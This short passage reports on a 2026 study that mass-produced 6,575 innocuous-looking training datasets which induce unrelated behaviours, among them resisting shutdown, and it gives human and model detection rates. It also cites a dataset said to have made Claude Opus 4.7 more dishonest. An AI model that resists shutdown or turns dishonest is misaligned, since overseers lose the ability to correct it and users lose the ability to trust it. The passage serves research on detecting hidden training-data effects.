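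Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) have made such tests easier with *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They built 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data but produce one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting being shut down. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets identified a behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was correct in 86%. Ye and colleagues also cite an example from outside the laboratory, a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest after its release.
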